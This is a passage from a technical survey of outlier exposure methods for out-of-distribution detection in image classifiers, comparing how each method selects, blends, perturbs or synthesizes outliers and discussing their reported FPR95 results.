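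No single collection has taken its place. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) uses 300K Random Images, a subset of the old collection that has become a common substitute. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues) uses Tiny ImageNet, and Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) still uses the original. Differences between papers' results therefore often reflect the choice of outliers as well as the method.

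### Selecting outliers from a large pool

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their outliers at random. As training progresses, the network comes to give low confidence to most random outliers, and these then contribute little to further learning. Several later methods therefore try to pick outliers that contribute more.

In 2020, Li and Vasconcelos proposed background resampling, which gives every outlier in the pool a weight. The method trains the network to lower the weighted outlier loss, raises the weights of the outliers whose loss is still high, and repeats. After several rounds, it uses the weights to pick a smaller set. The main benefit is that training on this set takes less computation.

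NTOM and ATOM, from 2021, repeat the selection throughout training. At each pass, they draw a large random pool, use the current network to score how familiar each candidate is, and sort the candidates by score. They train on outliers near the familiar end of the list, and can skip a fraction of the most familiar ones. Only ATOM also perturbs inputs during training, to make the detector robust to attack.

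This strategy is greedy because it relies entirely on the network's current estimate of which outliers are hard. POEM, from 2022, allows for errors in that estimate by keeping a probability distribution over possible boundaries between familiar data and outliers. Each round, it draws one boundary at random from the distribution, trains on the candidates closest to that boundary, and updates the distribution. This technique, called Thompson sampling, occasionally selects candidates from parts of the pool that a greedy search would ignore.

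DOS, from 2024, also explicitly selects for variety. It clusters the candidates by their internal features and takes the hardest outlier from each cluster. If the network confuses school buses with trucks, a greedy method might fill a batch with near-identical pictures of school buses, whereas DOS would probably put them in one cluster and take only one.

Two papers from 2023 tested mining and POEM against simpler baselines and got conflicting results. The table shows FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over five test sets. The first two columns come from Wang and colleagues, who used ATOM, and the last two from Zhu and colleagues, who used NTOM.

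| Method | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images as outliers | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images as outliers | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet as outliers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OE | 4.7% | 43.1% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| Energy margins, random outliers | 3.5% | 36.3% | 18.2% | 27.9% |
| ATOM or NTOM | 2.8% | 37.8% | 17.8% | 27.6% |
| POEM | 2.8% | 34.8% | 17.8% | 26.5% |

POEM trains with an energy loss, so energy training on random outliers is a fairer comparison than standard OE. On that comparison, POEM is better in all four columns, by between 0.4 and 1.5 points, and the two papers roughly agree. When Zhu and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data, POEM was slightly worse, at 67.8% against 66.9%. Compared with standard OE, POEM looks clearly better in the first two columns and clearly worse in the third. Most of the apparent conflict over selection therefore seems to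 come from the difference in loss.

The table also suggests that whether energy margins beat the uniform target depends on the outlier set, since they do with 80 Million Tiny Images but not with Tiny ImageNet. Shen and colleagues report exactly the same figures for the two losses as Zhu and colleagues, to the decimal, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

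### Hard outliers and varied outliers

A batch holds a limited number of outliers, so filling it with hard ones leaves less room for varied ones. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they gave difficult outliers more weight in training. Detection improved on the hardest test sets but became slightly worse on noise and similar inputs. When most outliers resemble familiar images, the network gets little training in rejecting inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

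Training on hard outliers does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs that resemble the familiar data. In a near-OOD test by Wang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, POEM accepted 35.1% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, while standard OE accepted 29.4%. POEM selects outliers close to the boundary, which should have given it an advantage in this test. It may have done worse because the boundary it refines separates familiar images from the training outliers, and the CIFAR-100 images may lie elsewhere.

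To test the effect of diversity alone, Zhu and colleagues sorted outliers into five groups from least to most diverse and ran standard OE on each. The most diverse group gave the lowest FPR95, but all five groups were within about three points of one another.

### Mixing outliers with other images

Selection presupposes a large pool. When outliers are scarce, a method can instead generate new ones from those it has. (Generating outliers without any real ones to start from is a separate line of work.)

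MixOE blends each outlier with a familiar image, pixel by pixel, and blends the training targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,u$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all its probability on the correct class, $u$ is the uniform distribution, and $m$ is a random number between zero and one. With ten classes and $m = 0.7$, a blend of a cat and a mountain has a target of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.03 for each other class. This trains the network's confidence to fall gradually between familiar images and outliers, instead of suddenly at some arbitrary point.

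MixOE is meant for fine-grained tasks, such as classifying birds by species and rejecting species the classifier has not learned. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues on other tasks, it was about equal to standard OE on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, where it raised FPR95 from 27.7% to 35.3%, and on ImageNet, where it raised FPR95 from 61.9% to 70.1%.

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the network's outputs instead of its input images. They run the familiar image and the outlier through the network separately, average the two sets of logits with weights $m$ and $1-m$, and train the network to bring the result close to the blended target. They also test a consistency term, which penalizes the distance between these averaged logits and the network's logits for the blended image.

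They trained on birds, aircraft and butterflies, holding out some classes of each as test novelty. The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of about 2.4 million web images, after they had removed pictures of all three subjects. These are their FPR95 figures for the setting in which every value of $m$ is equally likely:

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
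| MixOE with consistency | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Logit mixing with consistency | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Logit mixing by itself is worse than MixOE on all three datasets. This makes sense because the network then processes only ordinary images, and nothing in training controls how it handles inputs that fall between them. The consistency term reintroduces blended images and accounts for nearly all of the benefit, since MixOE improves by a similar amount on birds when the same term is added. On birds, the term also lowers accuracy on the known species, from 84.9% to 79.6% for MixOE and from 82.8% to 81.5% for logit mixing. All of these error rates are surprisingly low for a test on closely related classes, so they need replication before anyone relies on them.

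Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, blends outliers to make the outlier set more diverse. A random blend can easily be something the network already rejects, so diverseMix adjusts the proportions according to the two original images, aiming to produce blends that are new to the network. Yao and colleagues report that it reduced FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with advanced earlier methods. These are percentages of the earlier error rates, so they look larger than the differences in percentage points.

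### Extrapolating from the outliers at hand

Blending produces images that lie between existing ones. DivOE, a method by Zhu and colleagues, tries to produce images outside that range by changing an outlier until the network becomes more confident about it.

Each training step starts with a normal batch of outliers. DivOE sets aside a fraction $r$ of them, usually half. For each of these it computes how the outlier loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss:

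$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x + a \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{OE}}(x))\big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. Repeating this step several times produces a version of the outlier on which the network is overconfident. DivOE then trains the network toward the uniform target on both the altered and the unaltered outliers. It uses the same procedure that attackers use to fool classifiers to look for gaps in the outlier set's coverage.

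The uniform target would be wrong if altering an outlier turned it into a familiar object. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the procedure starts from a real outlier. Even with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.15, the changes looked like visible noise rather than a different object.

| Familiar data | FPR95, standard OE | FPR95, DivOE | Accuracy, standard OE | Accuracy, DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
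| CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 11.7% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 60.1% | 75.9% | 75.7% |

The gains are small but consistent, with almost no loss of accuracy. DivOE can also be combined with methods that select outliers. On CIFAR-10, adding it lowered FPR95 from 17.8% to 15.2% for POEM and from 17.8% to 15.3% for NTOM. The fraction $r$ of outliers that DivOE alters matters, because altering every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than with standard OE. This is another case of the trade-off between hard and varied outliers. A very large $\epsilon$ also removed the benefit.

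### Worst cases in a Wasserstein ball

DivOE limits how far each outlier may move. Wang and colleagues instead limit the average movement over the whole set, which lets them prove a result about novel test inputs.

They measure the difference between two collections of inputs by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the members of one collection must move to turn it into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the training outliers contains every collection within distance $\rho$ of them. With a radius of 1, one can shift every outlier by 1, or shift a tenth of them by 10 and leave the rest unchanged.

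Wang and colleagues' method, DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning), trains the network against the worst collection in the ball, meaning the one with the highest outlier loss. Let $R(w)$ be the expected loss of a network with weights $w$ in deployment, which is its classification loss on familiar data plus $\alpha$ times its outlier loss on the actual novelty. Let $R_\rho(w)$ be the same quantity with the worst collection in the ball in place of the actual novelty. If $\hat{w}$ are the weights that DAL learns, then with high probability

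$$R(\hat{w}) \;\le\; \min_w R_\rho(w) \;+\; \alpha L \max\{W - \rho,\, 0\} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

$W$ is the distance between the training outliers and the actual novel inputs. $L$ is the most that the outlier loss can change when an input moves by one unit. The last term, $\varepsilon$, shrinks as the two training sets grow.

A similar bound holds for standard OE, but its middle term is $\alpha L W$, so it grows with any difference between the training outliers and the novel inputs. With DAL, if the novel inputs are at distance 12 and the radius is 10, only the remaining distance of 2 counts toward the bound.

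A larger radius raises the first term, because the network has to do well on more collections. Once the ball is large enough to include the familiar data, the worst case requires low confidence on familiar images too. The bound can't be used to choose the radius, since $W$ depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues chose their radius with validation data.

Searching over all collections in the ball is impossible, so DAL solves an equivalent problem for one outlier at a time. It looks for a perturbation $p$ that maximizes the outlier loss minus $\gamma$ times the size of $p$. DAL lowers $\gamma$ if the perturbations in a batch are smaller than $\rho$ on average and raises it if they are larger. It takes ten steps of this search for each outlier, then trains the network on the result. It perturbs the network's internal features instead of the pixels, which takes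 less computation. But these features change throughout training and ten steps may not find the worst case, so the theorem applies to an idealized version of the algorithm.

With 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, DAL lowered standard OE's average FPR95 from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 varied by test set, with FPR95 falling from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on Places365. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DAL lowered FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.5%, whereas POEM did not improve on standard OE.

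DOE, also from 2023, perturbs the network's weights instead of the outliers. In a linear layer with weight matrix $M$, replacing $M$ by $M(I + A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, has the same effect as replacing the input $x$ by $x + Ax$. Changing the weights can therefore have the same effect as changing every outlier at once. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, DOE had a much lower FPR95 than standard OE on CIFAR-10, at 7.4%, but a higher one on CIFAR-100, at 30.7%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell to 71.4%, four points below standard OE. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, combine the two ideas by searching for harmful weight changes and using the Wasserstein distance to measure how much additional novelty the implied outliers cover.

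### Familiar classes in the outlier set

All these methods assume that the outlier set contains no examples of the familiar classes. Large web collections do contain pictures of familiar classes, such as cats and trucks, and removing them takes work. Wang and colleagues dropped every image whose label matched a familiar class, which is possible only when the collection has usable labels.

Familiar images in the outlier set give the network conflicting training targets. With ten classes, a cat should get a high probability for "cat" as a labeled example, but 10% for each class as a supposed outlier. With unlimited data, this would do little damage to detection, because the ideal network would give cats middling confidence and real outliers less. Some methods rely on this and deliberately train on mixed data. The damage is greater in actual training, because the gradient of the outlier loss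 is largest on the images the network is most confident about, which are the familiar ones.

To measure the effect, Fukuda and Aizawa kept half of the CIFAR training images as labeled examples and mixed the other half into the outliers in different proportions. The table shows FPR95 averaged over six test sets, with the energy score as the detector.

| Familiar images among the outliers | CIFAR-10, uniform target | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, uniform target | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
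|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% |

Without training on outliers, FPR95 was 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100. So on CIFAR-100, training on an outlier set with 90% familiar images was worse than training without outliers. But contamination of 10%, which is already a lot for a collection that someone has tried to clean, raised FPR95 by less than half a point on either dataset.

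TaylorOE, their remedy, changes the outlier loss so that it largely ignores inputs on which the network is very confident. The standard loss averages $-\ln p$ over the classes, and $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It can also be written as an infinite sum, its Taylor series around $p = 1$, and TaylorOE keeps only the first $t$ terms:

$$-\ln p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n} \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

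(The paper prints $n!$ in the denominator, which is evidently a slip. That series sums to something other than $-\ln p$, and its terms shrink so fast that $t$ would barely matter beyond ten, whereas the reported results depend on much larger values.)

With $t = 20$, the sum can't exceed about 3.6, however small $p$ gets. If the network gives one of ten classes 0.9991 and each of the others 0.0001 on a familiar image, the gradient for the leading logit is 0.90 under the standard loss and about 0.002 under TaylorOE. For the earlier outlier, with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others, the gradient is 0.81 under the standard loss and 0.14 under TaylorOE. TaylorOE's gradient is therefore about 80 times larger on the outlier than on the familiar image, whereas the standard loss has a larger gradient on the familiar image.

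TaylorOE was much better than standard OE on heavily contaminated outlier sets. It also lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by almost nine points when the outliers were supposedly clean, so handling contamination can't be its only advantage.

The best value of $t$ depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, it was 20 when 90% of the outlier set was familiar and 30 when half of it was. On CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value Fukuda and Aizawa tried, because with 100 classes even an ordinary outlier gets very small probabilities for most classes. They acknowledge that this dependence on the data makes the method harder to tune.

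Contamination is a particular problem for methods that look for hard outliers, because a familiar image in the outlier set looks like the hardest outlier. Fukuda and Aizawa tested this with a set that was half familiar images. On CIFAR-100, the resampling method of Li and Vasconcelos raised the FPR95 of standard OE from 54.6% to 55.0%, and DivOE raised it to 56.9%. Resampling slightly lowered the FPR95 of TaylorOE, from 45.5% to 44.7%, but DivOE raised it to 47.6%. Fukuda and Aizawa suggest that DivOE and TaylorOE work against each other, since DivOE creates outliers on which the network is overconfident and TaylorOE reduces the influence of such outliers.

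## Synthesizing outliers with feature sampling and generative models

All the methods so far need some real outliers, even if they then blend or shift them, but some applications have almost none. A hospital may have thousands of scans of common conditions and hardly any of the rare ones that a classifier should flag. A large collection of web images doesn't help much if they look so unlike scans that the network soon learns to reject them all.

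In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out a further difficulty in object detection, the task of locating and labeling each object in a picture. A street photograph can contain both a familiar car and an unfamiliar moose, so the picture as a whole is neither familiar nor an outlier. Synthesized outliers avoid these problems in principle because a method can produce as many as it needs and place them wherever the network needs training.

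### Images from a GAN

The second network that Lee and colleagues trained in 2017 was part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images and learns to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Lee and colleagues also rewarded the generator for images on which the classifier's output was close to uniform, so the images should be realistic enough to fool the discriminator but hard to classify.

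Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN-generated images with real outliers in 2018. They trained a classifier together with a GAN, then fine-tuned the same classifier on 80 Million Tiny Images. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images the classifier rejects.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
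| GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN outliers, then real ones | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN improved the overall ranking slightly but made FPR95 worse. FPR95 depends mostly on the outliers that look most familiar, so those probably became harder to separate. On both datasets, adding real outliers helped far more than the GAN had.

The comparison is a little unfair to the GAN, because Hendrycks and colleagues ran it with default settings and without the tuning it was designed for. They also couldn't try it on Tiny ImageNet or Places365, because the GANs they used could not reliably generate such images. Image generators are much better now, so the result may no longer hold.

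### Sampling the edge of a Gaussian

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates feature vectors instead of images. During training, it keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, taken from the layer just before the logits. From these it computes a mean $\mu_k$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features spread around their means. It then treats each class as a Gaussian, a cloud that is densest at its mean, draws random vectors $v$ from it, and keeps only those in the thin outer part:

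$$\mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon$$

The vectors it keeps are the virtual outliers. The final layer turns each one into logits, which give an energy $E(v)$, and a small extra network $\phi$ rescales this energy. VOS adds the following loss, multiplied by a weight, to the normal training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ln(1 + e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ln(1 + e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

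This pushes $\phi(E)$ up for outliers and down for familiar inputs. Unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, VOS has no energy margins to tune, although it does need a value for $\epsilon$.

Du and colleagues demonstrate the method with three clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary classifier was highly confident even far from all three, while one trained with virtual outliers was confident only near them. To illustrate the sampling step, suppose a cluster of cats is centered at $(0, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Its density is 0.159 at the center and about 0.0018 at a distance of 3. With $\epsilon = 0.0018$, VOS keeps only the draws that land more than 3 from the center, about one in 90. It would discard $(-1, 2)$, which is 2.2 from the center, and keep $(-2.5, 2)$, which is 3.2 away.

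Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, which changes how far Gaussian draws fall from the center. With 512 entries and the same standard deviation, nearly all draws lie about 22.6 from the center, and the most distant 1% begin at about 24.3. So if the features are Gaussian, the virtual outliers are only slightly farther from the center than typical familiar examples.

For object detection, Du and colleagues compared VOS with GAN outliers and with the energy score alone, using the same ResNet-50 network. The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar objects accepted as familiar. The familiar objects come from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or Berkeley DeepDrive, a set of driving scenes, and the unfamiliar ones come from MS-COCO.

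| Method | PASCAL VOC | Berkeley DeepDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 56.9% | 60.1% |
| GAN outliers | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 44.3% |

VOS clearly beat the GAN here, and it did not reduce the detector's accuracy on familiar objects. But on the driving scenes, CSI, a method that uses no outliers, reached 47.1%, so VOS's lead over the best alternative was small.

The results for image classification are much weaker. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, all ran VOS as a baseline. Each also reports the energy score of a network trained without outliers:

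| Familiar data | Who ran the test | Average FPR95, energy score alone | Average FPR95, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | Tao and colleagues | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and Zhang | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gao and colleagues | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Li and Zhang | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gao and colleagues | 55.8% | 60.3% |

In these tests the virtual outliers added essentially nothing. (The VOS figure for ImageNet may be slightly wrong. Tao and colleagues list identical results for two of the four test sets, and the entries average 20.2%.)

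### Nearest neighbors and walks between classes

Tao and colleagues argue that real features need not follow Gaussian distributions. Their method, NPOS, scales each feature vector to length one and measures the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the training examples. A large distance indicates a sparse region, so NPOS treats the vectors with the largest distances as the edge of the familiar data. It makes several copies of each edge vector, adds Gaussian noise to them, and keeps the copy with the largest $k$-th-neighbor distance as an outlier. A small classifier then learns to separate these outliers from familiar features, while another loss pulls the features of each class toward a common prototype.

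Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 was 41.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and the MSP, 19.2% with VOS, 15.1% with an improved version of VOS and 5.8% with NPOS. They credit the synthesized outliers for the drop from 41.9% to 5.8%, since NPOS also uses an MSP at test time. But NPOS also changes the classification loss, and the tighter clusters this produces could by themselves make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

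Li and Zhang object that VOS and NPOS produce outliers that bunch together near the edge of the familiar data. Their method, HamOS, explores the space between classes by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique borrowed from mechanics. It treats a point in feature space as a particle on a hilly landscape, gives it a random push, follows its motion for a few steps and records where it ends up. For two classes $u$ and $v$, the height of the landscape at a point $z$ is

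$$U(z) = -\ln \frac{d_u(z) + d_v(z)}{2}$$

where $d_u(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in class $u$. The low ground is far from both classes, so the particle tends to drift away from them.

Each walk starts midway between two class centers and lasts five rounds. HamOS runs walks between each class and its four nearest neighbors, so a class contributes up to 20 outliers to a batch. The points reached early in a walk tend to be closer to the familiar data than later ones, which gives the network a mix of hard and easy outliers. The training loss depends on how similar each outlier is to the class prototypes. (As Li and Zhang print it, minimizing this loss would make the network more confident about outliers, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

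Li and Zhang fine-tuned the same pretrained networks with each method. CIDER is the technique that HamOS uses to shape the familiar features, so its row shows roughly what HamOS would achieve without outliers. These are average FPR95 figures, as shares of unfamiliar images accepted:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, no outliers | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
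| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS is the best of the four on every dataset, but its outliers account for a modest part of its lead. It improves on CIDER by about six points on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and less than two on ImageNet-1K. Li and Zhang report that HamOS takes about as long to train as VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

NPOS does much worse here than in the experiments by Tao and colleagues, and it is worse than CIDER on two of the three datasets. Gao and colleagues report even worse results for it on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 91.8% and an AUROC of 52%, which is close to random guessing. Those results are probably a poor measure of NPOS, because the study scored every method by the energy of its logits, and NPOS does not train an ordinary final layer to produce logits.

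### Decoding outliers into pictures

Sampling feature vectors takes little compute, but people can't tell by looking at one whether it represents something unfamiliar. Dream-OOD (2023) turns sampled vectors into images with Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a numerical representation of a written prompt. Dream-OOD first trains a feature space in which each image's vector is close to the representation of its class name. It then samples points from the sparse edge of each class and gives them to Stable Diffusion in place of the prompt's representation. The classifier trains on the resulting images as it would on collected outliers.

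BOOD, from 2025, takes the features of familiar inputs that lie closest to the classifier's decision boundary, nudges them until they cross it, and decodes the results into images.

OAL, a method from Gao and colleagues, makes outliers from Stable Diffusion's latents rather than its finished images. A latent is the compressed version of an image that Stable Diffusion works on before converting it to pixels. OAL averages each column of the latent to a single number. It also samples outliers from feature space in much the same way as NPOS. One loss pushes both kinds of outlier away from the familiar features, and another trains the classifier to imitate a larger pretrained network, the teacher.

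Gao and colleagues give these training times for CIFAR-100:

| Method | Preparing and generating outliers | Training the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | none | 2.4 hours |
| VOS | part of training | 12.6 hours |
| Dream-OOD | 18.3 hours | 8.5 hours |
| OAL | 0.5 hours | 8.7 hours |

The Dream-OOD times come from its own paper, so the hardware may differ. They include about ten hours to generate 100,000 images, or 0.36 seconds per image. OAL generates only 300 outliers, at about six seconds each, so it seems to save time by making fewer outliers rather than by skipping image generation.

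Gao and colleagues compare OAL's detection results with published figures for the other methods. Averaged over three test sets, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 90% for GAN outliers, 59% for Dream-OOD and 51% for OAL. The gap between the GAN and Dream-OOD suggests that better generators help, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The underlying classifiers differ in accuracy (70% and 79%), and since Gao and colleagues built their code on OpenOOD, the OAL figure may use the opposite definition of FPR95 from the others.

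Their ablation, which removes parts of OAL one at a time, is better controlled:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Average FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.8% | 76.2% |
| Both kinds of outlier, no teacher | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| Teacher, no outliers | 51.5% | 77.4% |
| Teacher and feature-space outliers | 48.7% | 77.7% |
| Teacher and both kinds of outlier | 51.3% | 76.9% |

Without the teacher, the outliers made no difference to detection and slightly lowered accuracy. With the teacher, adding both kinds of outlier left FPR95 about the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that the diffusion outliers help, but they base this on the best of three runs, which reached 47.0%. The last row gives the mean of all three runs, whose standard deviation was about four points.

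### Mixing the network's own features

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) relies on neural collapse rather than a density estimate or a generator. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training set. The features of each class shrink toward their mean, and the class means end up equally far from the overall center and evenly spread around it.

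BootOOD makes an outlier by taking a weighted average of two features from different classes, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If every class mean lies at distance $m$ from the center and there are $C$ classes, the average of two class means lies at distance $r$, where

$$r^2 = m^2\Big[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\Big)\Big]$$

With ten classes and equal weights, $r$ is about $0.67m$. Mixed features are therefore closer to the center than familiar ones, and BootOOD trains an auxiliary part of the network to assign each mixed feature to one of four inner shells. At test time, BootOOD discards this part and applies a standard score.

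The printed algorithm does not quite follow this reasoning, because it rescales every mixed feature to length one before measuring the distance, which removes most of the shrinkage. The results are also puzzling. On CIFAR-10, using the length of the feature vector as the score gives an FPR95 of 31.3% on near-OOD data, compared with 62.3% for the same network's MSP. On CIFAR-100, the length score has an AUROC of 43%, which is worse than guessing, even though BootOOD is designed to separate inputs by length. Wang, Qin and colleagues use a different score for each dataset and say they chose it using familiar validation images. The main results may be somewhat optimistic, because it is impossible to tell from familiar images alone which score best detects unfamiliar ones.

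Still, this is one of the few papers to compare synthesized outliers with standard OE on real ones. Its near-OOD results include AUPR with the familiar images as the positive class. On CIFAR-10, standard OE reached 94.6% and BootOOD 93.8%. On CIFAR-100, BootOOD led by 84.9% to 83.8%. These gaps are far smaller than the one between real and GAN outliers in 2018. But the results cover only near-OOD data, where collected outliers help least, so they don't show that synthesized outliers can replace a large, varied collection of real ones.

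### Virtual outliers that are really familiar

The cutoff in VOS checks a draw only against the class that produced it, so VOS can keep a point that belongs with another class. In the example with cats and dogs, it would also keep the point $(3.2, 0)$, which is 3.2 from the center of the cats but only 0.8 from the center of the dogs, so it looks like an ordinary dog. Li and Zhang plotted the virtual outliers for CIFAR-10 and found that some from VOS may fall inside familiar clusters. Their plot flattens 128 dimensions into two, which distorts distances, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

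NPOS can have the same problem. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on adding new classes to a trained classifier, notes that some NPOS outliers lie within the training samples. Their energy is very far from the threshold for outliers, so a few of these mislabeled points can have a large influence on a loss that grows with this distance. BOOD has a related risk, because a feature pushed just across the boundary between cats and dogs may decode into a picture of a dog.

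As a safeguard, HamOS estimates how strongly each new point belongs to any familiar class, and rejects the point if this estimate is more than about 11% higher than at the start of the walk. Unlike the VOS cutoff, this check covers every class. It still relies on the starting point, midway between two classes, being unfamiliar, which may not be true if the classes overlap.

Occasional mistakes may not matter much, given how little harm 10% contamination did in the experiments by Fukuda and Aizawa.

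### Learning to recognize the generator

A generated picture can differ from a photograph in ways unrelated to its subject, such as a slight blur or a regular pattern in the pixels. A classifier can lower its outlier loss by learning to detect these artifacts instead of unfamiliar content, just as it can memorize added noise. In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved when they edited the outliers to resemble the familiar data more, and they suggest that the unedited outliers contained easy cues.

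Artifacts or a lack of variety in the GAN's images might equally well explain why they helped so little on CIFAR-10. With Dream-OOD, the risk that a detector learns to recognize artifacts seems real, since the familiar CIFAR images are tiny photographs and the outliers come from a modern image generator. One could test for this by having the same generator produce images of familiar classes, such as cats. A detector that rejects the generated cats along with the generated outliers has learned to recognize the generator. Training on those cats with their correct label should stop the detector from treating artifacts as a sign of an outlier.

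OAL has a more basic version of this problem. Its familiar features come from the classifier, while its diffusion outliers start as column averages of a latent. Because the two differ in origin regardless of what they depict, separating them may teach the classifier nothing about unfamiliar images. This would be consistent with the ablation.

VOS, NPOS and HamOS avoid pixel artifacts because they add outliers near the end of the network. But the earlier layers, which turn images into features, never process an unfamiliar image during training. If those layers map a moose to the middle of the cluster for cars, even a perfect boundary around that cluster won't flag the moose as unfamiliar.

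## How far detection carries over to unseen kinds of novelty

The network trains on one set of outliers, collected by people or made by a generator, and then has to detect others. The training loss controls its output only on inputs like those in training. With unlimited data, the ideal network learns the probability that an input is familiar rather than an auxiliary outlier. If neither source would ever produce a given input, this probability is undefined, and the network's output on that input doesn't affect the training loss.

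A network that rejects only the kinds of outlier it trained on can have the same training loss as one that rejects everything unfamiliar. Training can produce either one, depending on the architecture, the optimizer and the variety of the outliers, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments. DAL's bound is only a partial exception because it covers only novelty within a chosen distance of the training outliers.

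### Evidence that detection carries over

One of the best examples is a house-number classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with everyday web photographs as outliers. They tested it on emojis and other icons, and on photographs of letters from street signs and other sources, leaving out number icons and letters that look like digits, such as "O" and "l". To catch 95% of the icons, the original classifier had to reject 11.4% of house numbers. Training with outliers reduced this to 0.3%. For letters, the rate fell from 6.4% to 0.1%.

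A photographed letter looks much more like a house number than like a landscape. A network that had only learned to recognize landscapes would probably have accepted the letters, so this one seems to have learned something about digits. However, the task was fairly easy, since the AUROC on letters was already 97.9% without training on outliers. The collection of 80 million web images also probably contains some signs and icons.

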